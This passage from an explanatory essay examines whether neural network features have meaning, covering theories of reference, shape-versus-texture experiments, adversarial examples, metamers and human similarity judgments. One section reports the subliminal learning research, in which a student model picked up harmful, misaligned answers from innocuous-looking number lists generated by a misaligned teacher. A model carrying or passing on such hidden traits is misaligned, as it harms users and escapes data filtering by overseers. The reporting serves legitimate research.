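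In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions. They think it could not then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. A proposal by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard suggests how part of this might be possible. Eichholtz (2023) examines it in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. Suppose the word embeddings put "dog" and "wolf" 2 units apart, "dog" and "teapot" 4, and "wolf" and "teapot" 5. If three clusters of photographs are also 2, 4 and 5 units apart, only one way of assigning the words to the clusters preserves all three distances. But if "dog" and "wolf" were both 5 units from "teapot", and the clusters matched, swapping the clusters assigned to "dog" and "wolf" would preserve the distances too. How much text reveals about the world therefore depends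 partly on how distinctive these patterns are, which researchers can measure.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that the same words can express different things on different occasions, so a speaker's intentions must determine which meaning is right, and that language models have no such intentions. Even if this is correct about outputs, it does not obviously extend to activations, since people's inner states have content without anyone intending them to mean something.

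### Reference through text

"Grounding" has meant several things in the debate over these arguments. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds, which Cojocariu (2026) briefly defines in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, relational grounding to other linguistic representations, and epistemic grounding to a body of knowledge. Communicative grounding is the process of speakers adjusting to one another to reach a shared understanding. Cojocariu agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding matters for this problem, but does not agree that they have solved it. If these kinds are in fact separate, a language model could be weak on how things look and feel and still refer to them.

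In a 2026 post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. First, the state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

They think text can satisfy the first condition because the people who write it live in the world, and what they write reflects it. People also rely on long chains of connection to things, for example when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books, though language models rely on such chains completely. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that the connection lies in the relational traces people leave in language when they refer to things.

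The main example given for the second condition is the later training that makes chatbots more accurate. Whether an answer is true depends on how the world is, so this training should preserve states that carry the relevant information. But training usually rewards answers that a rater accepts as true or that match an answer key. If raters share a false belief, a state that leads the model to repeat that belief will be just as successful.

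Learning to predict text may sometimes be enough to give a model's features meaning. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game have developed internal states that encode the position of the pieces and affect the next prediction. This is a favourable case, because the position determines which moves are legal, and few topics people write about have such strict rules.

### Dogs, or pixels that lower the loss

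The selection condition is meant to solve a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies this problem to neural networks. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog. Light reflected from the dog and an image on the retina also precede the state each time, so why is it about the dog and not one of these? And if a horse in poor light sometimes produces the state too, correlation alone cannot show whether the state means "dog" and has occurred by mistake, or means "dog or badly lit horse" and has occurred correctly.

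In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories in which a state's content depends on its function. On these theories, a state represents whatever its history has given it the function of indicating, so the training objective helps determine what a feature means.

Suppose that 1,000 of the classifier's training photographs are labelled "dog", of which 990 show dogs and 10 show wolves. The dog pattern appears for all 1,000. Each time, it raises the probability of the label "dog" from 0.2 to 0.8, which reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.22, so the real dogs account for 99% of the total reduction. One can therefore say that training kept the pattern because it indicated dogs, and that responding to a wolf is an error.

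One can also say that training kept the feature because it indicated a certain arrangement of pixels, perhaps a texture of fur, that went with the label "dog", rather than because it indicated dogs. This description accounts for the whole reduction in loss and makes the response to the wolves correct. It also fits the loss formula better, because the loss would have been higher if the network had not responded to the ten wolves. A defender of the "dog" description can reply that the pixels went with the label only because people were looking at dogs.

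(Strictly, neither description makes the content "pixels that lower the loss". Lowering the loss is why training kept the pattern, just as helping animals to survive is why evolution kept eyes, but what eyes show an animal is its surroundings, not its own survival.)

Suppose the same pattern, active for exactly the same images, develops in two other networks. One fills in missing parts of photographs, and its score depends only on the pixels. The other controls a robot that earns reward only for finding real lost dogs. A poster of a dog activates the pattern but earns the robot nothing, so training kept the pattern because following it led to real dogs. The case that the pattern means "dog" is much stronger in the robot than in the network that fills in photographs. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory too, neither receiving images nor having a robot body guarantees that a model represents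 more than pixels, because that depends on how training selected the state.

They also suggest that if language models do represent things, the contents of those representations may be partly or wholly "alien", because the models' training and standards of success are so unlike ours. If so, a feature could refer to something in the world without matching any human concept.

In functional-role accounts, a state's meaning depends on how the system uses it now. On this view, a state means "dog" if dogs tend to produce it, if it makes the system expect barking, and if it makes the system less likely to answer "reptile". Landau and Keren hold that content depends both on a state's origins and on the later parts of the system that use it.

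A system's history and its present use can support different conclusions about what its states represent. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" has the person's inner organisation but no history, so on the older function theories its states have no content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that it would acquire content as it began to learn from its successes and failures. The CoinRun agent is a more realistic case. Its tendency to run right survived training because it led to coins, so someone who looks at its history could say that the agent failed to do its job when it ran past a coin, while someone who looks at present use would say that its inner states had only ever been about going right.

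### Non-human concepts, proxies and artefacts

Several philosophers take positions between the view that a feature means "dog" and the view that it means nothing. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. For example, a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use cues that people also use, such as overall shape or shoelaces, or it could use a texture typical of sweaters that people ignore. It could also use a coincidental pattern in the training images, such as the background. Engineers routinely reuse part of a trained network for a new task with good results, so the features cannot all be coincidences of one set of images. But a texture that people ignore would transfer just as well, so successful reuse does not show that the reliable features are human concepts.

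It is also uncertain which features humans use. Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, asks why anyone would expect a dog classifier to contain a unit for wet noses. People mention noses, ears and fur when asked how they recognise dogs, but they may rely on gait or the tilt of the head.

Freiesleben is more sceptical that single units store human concepts. He mainly criticises a 2017 study in which David Bau and colleagues compared the region of an image where a unit was active with the region that people had marked as, say, an aeroplane. They scored the overlap by dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. The highest score among the study's examples was 30%, which is about what two regions of 100 pixels would score if they shared 46 (46/154). Bau and colleagues counted anything above 4% as a match, and in one network as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up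 work, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average. These results are good evidence that those classifiers don't simply store each concept in its own unit, but a concept could still be spread over many units.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks have substitutes for concepts. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in some set, but not in at least one task outside it. Boge's evidence includes an image-generating network that drew fewer trees when researchers switched off units associated with trees. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and Boge argues that a network that connects smudges with beds has learned correlations between pixels and has no concept of a bed. However, the researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units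 that produced the smudges. This partly undermines Boge's argument, because the link to the smudges may not have been essential to how the network drew beds. The line between a proxy and a concept is also unclear. Freiesleben describes a child who can add only positive numbers as having learned addition to a degree, although the child, like a network with a proxy, succeeds at some tasks and fails at others.

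Boge also describes the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which a network has found something real and general that people have no concept for. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Networks often succeed through similar shortcuts, but in this problem the network has not. SciNet, a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum, shows how this could happen. It had to compress its data into three numbers. One came to track the damping and another the spring constant, both of which physicists already use, and the third was hardly active. As Boge points out, the researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew what to compare the numbers with. They would have had nothing to compare an unfamiliar quantity with.

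A feature that predicts well but makes no sense to people may not be a discovery, however. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose work Boge discusses, divides such features into artefacts and into inherent patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. An artefact can be real and still predict well. For example, if a hospital with sicker patients has a scanner that leaves a faint mark on its images, the mark will predict illness. A doctor would dismiss the mark as an equipment fault, but the loss formula does not distinguish it from other useful cues. Buckner's distinction matters when deciding what to do with such a feature, because the mark would stop predicting illness at another hospital, while an inherent pattern should still work there.

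### Similar structure and different content

Researchers usually measure agreement between models by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. One idea behind the Platonic representation hypothesis is that this agreement may show that the models' features are about the same world. Landau and Keren object that such a match cannot solve Fodor's problem, because comparing two structures does not determine what either one represents.

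A thermometer and a pressure gauge on a sealed, rigid tank of gas illustrate the objection that two systems can have similar structure without representing the same thing. Pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so both sets of readings will show the same days as most alike, though one instrument measures temperature and the other pressure. The strength of the objection depends on the theory of meaning. Williams and colleagues mention theories on which a state gets its content from a correspondence between the system's internal structure and that of some part of the world. A philosopher who accepts one of these would give similar structure more weight, but would still have to say which part of the world it corresponds to.

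### Where experiments can help

Some of these disagreements are about facts researchers can check. They can measure whether the pattern of relations in text is distinctive enough to match words with images, remove a feature to see whether the network depended on it, and look for tasks where a supposed concept fails. Williams and colleagues describe a case where philosophical criticism led to a better experiment. Early studies trained probes to detect from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one study described this as extracting the model's "belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes often relied on properties that correlated with truth only in the training examples, and argued that a belief must also affect what a system does. In a later study, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new sets of statements and changed activations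 along the directions their probes had found. The models then treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

Given a theory of content, training can provide evidence about what a pattern represents. If a pattern's function determines its content, researchers can correct the labels on the ten mislabelled wolves, retrain the classifier, and check whether the pattern still responds to wolves. If it stops, the original labels had been shaping the pattern's function.

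Tests of a model don't settle which theory of meaning is right. A reader's comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the point about understanding, since they claim only that a model's states can be about things. Whether being about something requires more than the right causes and functions is a question about what meaning is, and so is whether a model's history matters. If a random process happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained dog classifier, the two networks would give identical results in every test of their activations and outputs, but philosophers could still disagree about whether both represented dogs.

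## Behavioural experiments on the cues models use

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, the fur and often the background all indicate the same label, so a correct answer does not show which of them a network used. Researchers therefore build inputs in which the cues indicate different labels, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separated "get the coin" from "go right". Such experiments test claim (b), the claim of mismatch, by observing a network's behaviour without examining its internals.

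### A cat's shape and an elephant's skin

The best-known test of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018). It uses style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as one with the shape of a cat and the cracked grey skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all over a picture. For the cat-elephant image, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes other images, such as a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces.

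People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) is the number of answers that match the image's shape and N(texture) the number that match its texture. All other answers drop out. People had a shape bias of 96%, and ResNet-50 had one of 22%. Three other networks scored between 17% and 43%.

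Another 2018 paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the network VGG-19 on silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The network ranked the label for the shape first for only 5 of the 40, and its average rank was 209. However, shape counted for more than texture with artefacts and rigid objects, and for less with animals.

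The training objective helps to explain these results, because a network can get a low loss on ImageNet without learning what whole objects look like. Brendel and Bethge demonstrated this in 2019 with BagNet, a network that classifies a picture by adding up the evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, regardless of where they are in the picture. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

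Geirhos and Michaelis also repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. The architecture was the same, so in this case the data largely determined which features the network learned.

Kayyam (2026) disagrees in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that the texture bias of purely feed-forward CNNs comes from their architecture and that more data or altered training images will not remove it. The jump from 22% to 81% is hard to reconcile with this view. Kayyam could reply that the retrained network may be using short pieces of outline rather than the arrangement of the whole object, since the cue-conflict test cannot rule this out.

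### Problems with the shape-bias score

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that style transfer copies colour and local shapes, such as contours and parts of silhouettes, along with texture. A network that answers "clock" for an aeroplane full of clock faces may well be recognising the shape of a clock. People answered by choosing icons, which may have skewed the human scores by encouraging them to look for matching shapes. In the paper's own experiments, which suppressed one cue at a time, CNNs relied mainly on local shape. If this is right, CNNs differ from people less in preferring texture to shape than in relying on small parts of an object instead of the whole.

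*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found outlines that had leaked into the texture cue. The formula is also a problem because it is a ratio. Suppose one network names the shape in 40 of 1,000 images, the texture in 10, and neither in the rest. Its shape bias is 80%. A second network that names the shape in 400 and the texture in 400 has a shape bias of only 50%, although it recognised ten times as many shapes.

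*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids both problems. It uses pairs of images made of the same local pieces, arranged to depict a different object in each. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it cannot do from the pieces alone. Scores varied widely across the 86 networks tested. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was among the best, as were SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned to match images with text. When the researchers blocked the exchange of information between distant parts of the picture inside the high-scoring networks, the networks' performance collapsed, which is good evidence that they use the overall arrangement.

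Another approach is to remove texture from the images. In *ShapeY*, Nam, Rios and Mel (2026) rendered 200 three-dimensional objects from many viewpoints as 68,200 greyscale images. They tested whether the image that a network places nearest to a given view shows the same object. The test needs no category labels, so a network cannot fail merely because it learned different names.

### Larger models and the 2026 study of global shape

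The best networks now have a stronger shape bias than those tested in 2018. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion parameters, had a shape bias of 87%. In the same year, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier by checking which label best helped it remove noise from a picture. It scored 99%, slightly above people. Imagen was trained to reconstruct images, a task in which the position of every part matters.

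Besides increasing size, changing the training images can raise a model's score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that started blurred and low in contrast, then changed during training to follow the development of a child's eyesight. The training sets contained between 0.28 and 1.5 million images, which is small by current standards.

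A network with a high shape bias may still recognise shapes less well than people do. In a paper published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes with no internal detail. Others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third version, many small copies of objects filled the picture, which kept the internal details but destroyed the overall outline.

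When only the silhouette was available, the networks always did worse than people, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. This is compatible with Imagen's 99% shape bias, because the cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while silhouettes test how well it recognises objects from shape alone.

The study tested a range of networks, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one design, but the reason for the gap is less clear. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the gap as a structural problem that more data or larger models would not solve. Yet the article also gives training on large passive datasets as the leading explanation and lists new training data among the possible remedies. Comparing trained networks cannot separate the effects of architecture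 from those of training, because networks that differ in architecture usually differ in training as well.

Work on fragmented outlines suggests that the amount of training data matters. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise objects from 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels, in highly fragmented black-and-white pictures. In an earlier paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist and colleagues reported that people did well even when little of the outline was left, while most networks were barely above chance. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. A person sees far fewer distinct pictures in childhood, so even these networks probably did not learn to join up outlines in the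 way people do.

### Comparing mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Error consistency measures whether they tend to fail on the same images, after allowing for chance. If each is right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

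In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to images distorted in 65 ways, which varied in type (such as blurring or reduced contrast) and strength. They grouped the distortions by how much each one lowered human accuracy, because a blur that makes a picture unrecognisable to everyone is a poor test of whether a model sees as people do. Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, were the most consistently close to people. The difficulty of the images determined whether CNNs came closer to people than vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image interact from the first layer.

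People generally agreed with each other more than with any model about which images were hard. But under moderate distortion, when a model and a person both mislabelled an image, several models chose the same wrong label as the person nearly as often as another person did. So models that fail on different images from people may still confuse similar things.

### Relying on a cue and storing it

These experiments don't show what information a network stores. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained probes on texture-biased CNNs and could read an image's shape from the activations of late layers, even though the networks' answers followed texture.

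The same network can also rely on different cues at different times. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question. People are flexible too. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) cites work suggesting that people rely mainly on texture when they recognise something extremely quickly, although they usually go by shape when the two conflict. A difference in errors is therefore much stronger evidence that two systems weigh cues differently in a particular task than that one of them lacks a concept.

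### Adversarial examples as useful patterns

Texture is at least something people can see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, but which a network misclassifies. It is tempting to treat these errors as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of the alterations are patterns that really do predict the label in normal photographs. Their main experiment had five steps:

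1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as dog, frog and ship.
2. For each training photograph x, choose a new class t at random.
3. Use gradient steps to change the pixels, keeping the weights fixed, so as to make the loss for the answer t as small as possible. The altered photograph x′ must stay within a small distance ε of x.
4. Label x′ as t and discard the original label.
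5. Train a new network from random weights on these relabelled photographs only, then test it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look random. One picture of a dog is labelled "ship" and the next "frog", so someone could not learn the ten classes from the set. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the scores were 87.9% for the relabelled set and 96.6% for the original.

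The result of a second version is even harder to explain by what people can see in the images. Here t was always the next class in the list, so every dog had the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call every dog in the test a frog and do worse than guessing, but the new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

The test photographs had not been through step 3. The patterns that the new network learned must therefore occur in normal photographs of ships and frogs as well, and they must predict the right labels there. Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any number f(x) that one can compute from an input, whether or not a network uses it. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

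E[y · f(x)] > 0,

so that on average its sign agrees with the class. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst alteration δ of the permitted size:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The patterns in the experiment are useful but not robust.

A made-up example shows how a pattern can be very predictive but invisible to people. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and w is a fixed, random-looking pattern of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1. Pictures of dogs contain 0.01 × w, pictures of cats contain −0.01 × w, and everything else varies from pixel to pixel like independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. No one could see a 1% change beneath that much variation, but a network can multiply each pixel by its value in w and add the results. For a dog, the hidden pattern contributes 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 to the total, while the noise contributes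 a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √10,000 = 30. The sign of the total is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time. Subtracting 0.02 × w from a dog picture changes each pixel by just 2% of the full range but moves the total from about +100 to about −100, so the network answers "cat".

Training a network to minimise its loss favours using such a pattern, but human vision evidently uses it little or not at all. The experiment is therefore some of the strongest evidence that ordinary training can produce useful features outside human concepts.

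### Replies to the experiment

Several researchers published comments on the paper in the journal *Distill* in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about normal photographs, which shows that some adversarial examples are just bugs. His result weakens the claim in the paper's title more than the conclusion of its experiment, which requires only that some adversarial examples contain useful patterns.

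Gabriel Goh tested whether step 3 had added a little robust, possibly visible information about class t to the pictures. With random labels, this leaked information alone was enough for an accuracy of about 24%. With the "next class" labels it gave only about 7%, which is below chance, so it cannot explain the paper's 43.7% score. That makes the 43.7% better evidence than the paper's higher score with random labels.

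Eric Wallace offered another interpretation. He trained networks only on pictures that an earlier network had misclassified, using its wrong answers as labels and leaving the pictures unaltered. These networks also did far better than chance on normal test pictures. A model's mistakes evidently contain information about what else it has learned, which another model can recover.

It is also unclear how much these patterns are a property of the photographs and how much they depend on one way of learning from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features from ordinary label-based training were much less useful to networks trained with other objectives, such as filling in missing parts of pictures, while robust features remained useful. Gorton and Lewis (2025) traced adversarial examples to superposition, which would make some of them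 a by-product of how a network packs its features together.

The alterations can affect people too. Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that alterations designed to fool several networks at once also shifted people's answers when the pictures appeared for less than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Neither picture showed a cat, but people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The bias was small, whereas the same alterations changed the networks' answers outright. People and networks appear to share some sensitivity to these patterns but to weight them very differently.

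### Model metamers

An adversarial example contains a change that affects a network's output but that people hardly notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice but that hardly affect a network. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a natural image or sound, although it may look or sound quite different to people.

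Different inputs can produce the same activations in a network, making them metamers, because networks discard information. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels outputs 1.0 for both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so later layers that depend only on this unit can't tell the pairs apart. To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image. They then used gradient steps to adjust the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced matching activations at that layer. They kept only the images that the network classified the same way as the original.

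Metamers from early layers were usually recognisable. Those from late layers mostly looked like noise or meaningless patterns, and people asked to choose their category often did little better than guessing. Speech-recognition networks tested with spoken words and image networks trained without labels gave the same result. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples produced metamers that people recognised more easily, though still not as well as natural images.

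Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise the metamers, which suggests that machines don't share a notion of "cat" that covers pictures in which people see no cat. Much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, even when it was trained on the same task as the others. Metamers are also extremely unlike anything in the training data, so the network was not trained to separate them from real cats. They show that a network's category extends far beyond the human one, but not that the difference affects its answers on ordinary photographs.

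### Traits hidden in number sequences

Language models can also pick up information from data in which people see none. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal in various wordings, the copy answered "owl" about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

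More serious traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. Training on insecure code had made one teacher prone to harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

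The evidence suggests that the numbers do not contain a code for "owl" that models can read and people can't. A model that had the lists in its prompt, but was not trained on them, did not pick up the trait. The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, although the trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher and the student begin with identical weights, and that a small change Δ_T gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of slopes that says how each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ_T. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

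Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is a small positive number. The product of the two changes is Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs at all therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst not away from it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. With different starting weights, the guarantee fails.

They also tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave this network, the teacher, a few extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. They then trained a student network, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, to copy only those extra outputs on images of pure noise. The student could then recognise more than half of a set of real digits.

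Researchers have since looked for the part of the lists that carries the trait. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are "entangled" with an animal's name, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect can occur without this entanglement. They traced it mostly to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have continued the list differently. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect. Even paraphrasing the prompts usually did the same.

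Subliminal learning differs from learning the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, although in both cases a model learns from data that look meaningless. Those patterns help to classify normal photographs, and a network with new random weights can learn them. But a model that started from different weights than the teacher learns nothing about owls from the number lists, so the signal in the lists is closer to a trace of the teacher's weights than to a concept that people lack.

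## Comparing how people and vision models judge similarity

Two networks can label every picture correctly and still differ in which things they represent as similar. A person who can recognise a fox, a cat and a starfish also knows that the fox is more like the cat. An ordinary classifier is trained with a loss that treats every wrong label alike, whether it mistakes a fox for a cat or for a starfish, so there is good reason to look for a mismatch between its similarity judgments and people's.

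### The odd-one-out task and the THINGS data

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Participants don't have to name anything and can use any kind of similarity. The largest set of such judgments contains about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. It uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 objects.

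That is still a small sample, since 1,854 objects make more than a billion possible triplets. Martin Hebart and colleagues filled the gaps with a statistical model that describes each object by 66 numbers, none of them negative. Each number says how strongly the object has some property, such as being metallic. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the probability that people keep objects i and j together and reject k is

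P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

Fitting the model means finding the numbers that minimize the average −ln P over the choices people made. The loss has the same form as in next-word prediction, but here the right answers are human similarity judgments.

A vision network can do the odd-one-out task without any extra training. Researchers compute the dot product of the network's embeddings for each pair of the three pictures. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the network's odd one out. Random guessing would match a person's choice one third of the time. People often disagree, so even an ideal predictor would match only about two thirds of the individual choices in THINGS.

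### Representational similarity analysis

The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares how two systems arrange the same items as a whole. For each system, researchers make a table of how dissimilar every pair of items is, then correlate the two tables. The systems don't need matching parts, so researchers can compare a network with human judgments or with a brain.

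Take a lizard, a dog and a fern. Suppose people see pairs of these alongside many different third objects. They separate the lizard and the dog in 20% of trials, the lizard and the fern in 80%, and the dog and the fern in 90%. These percentages can serve as dissimilarities:

| People | Lizard | Dog | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fern | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

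Now suppose a network's embeddings are (1, 2, 3) for the lizard, (3, 1, 2) for the dog and (1, 3, 2) for the fern. A usual measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two embeddings. The lizard and the fern have a correlation of 0.5, so their dissimilarity is 0.5. The other correlations are −0.5 and −1:

| Network | Lizard | Dog | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
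| Dog | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fern | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The two tables use different scales, so RSA often compares only the order of the pairs. From most to least similar, the human ranks are 1 for lizard–dog, 2 for lizard–fern and 3 for dog–fern. The network's ranks for the same pairs are 2, 1 and 3. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − 6(1 + 1 + 0)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The systems agree that the dog and the fern are least alike, but they would give different answers in the odd-one-out task: people would reject the fern and the network would reject the dog. With all 1,854 objects, each table has about 1.7 million pairs.

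RSA compares the layout of the items but not how each system computes it. For example, one of the two toy networks that rate film reviews had separate neurons for favourability and length, while the other had neurons for their sum and difference. The straight-line distance between any two reviews is √2 times as large in the second network as in the first, so the ranks are identical and ρ = 1, even though no neuron in the second network tracks favourability alone. The distances also include length, which has no effect on the output. If the reviews vary much more in length than in favourability, the table will mostly reflect length.

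### Where the groupings differ

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives examples of which of three images people and vision models choose as the odd one out. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both choose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

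These examples come from a larger study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). Its 2024 preprint reports each model's THINGS scores. ViT-L, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, matched people on 34.84% of triplets, hardly better than guessing. DINOv2, trained without labels, did best with 51.24%.

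THINGS triplets are random, so they seldom test fine distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore collected a second set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Some of its triplets show three broadly different things, some show three pictures from one category, and the rest show two pictures from one category and one from another. On this last kind, ViT-L agreed with people 93.67% of the time. It was very good at telling categories apart and almost useless at judging which categories are alike, as one would expect of a loss that rewards only the first. (The pictures came from ImageNet, so the test was easier for a network trained on ImageNet labels.)

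In the preprint, Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear map from each unchanged network's embeddings to the human choices, which helps show whether the missing relations were absent from the activations or only had too little weight. The map raised agreement on THINGS from 43.20% to 61.53% for a version of the image–text network SigLIP, and from 51.24% to 60.51% for DINOv2. Much of the human arrangement was evidently present in these two networks but had too little weight relative to other differences between the pictures. ViT-L reached only 44.40%, up from 34.84%, so its last layers seem to have kept much less of the human arrangement, at least in a form that a linear map can recover.

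### Retraining networks on human-like judgments

THINGS has too few pictures for retraining a large network directly. The network soon fits those pictures too closely and loses skills it had before. Muttenthaler and colleagues worked around this in three steps:

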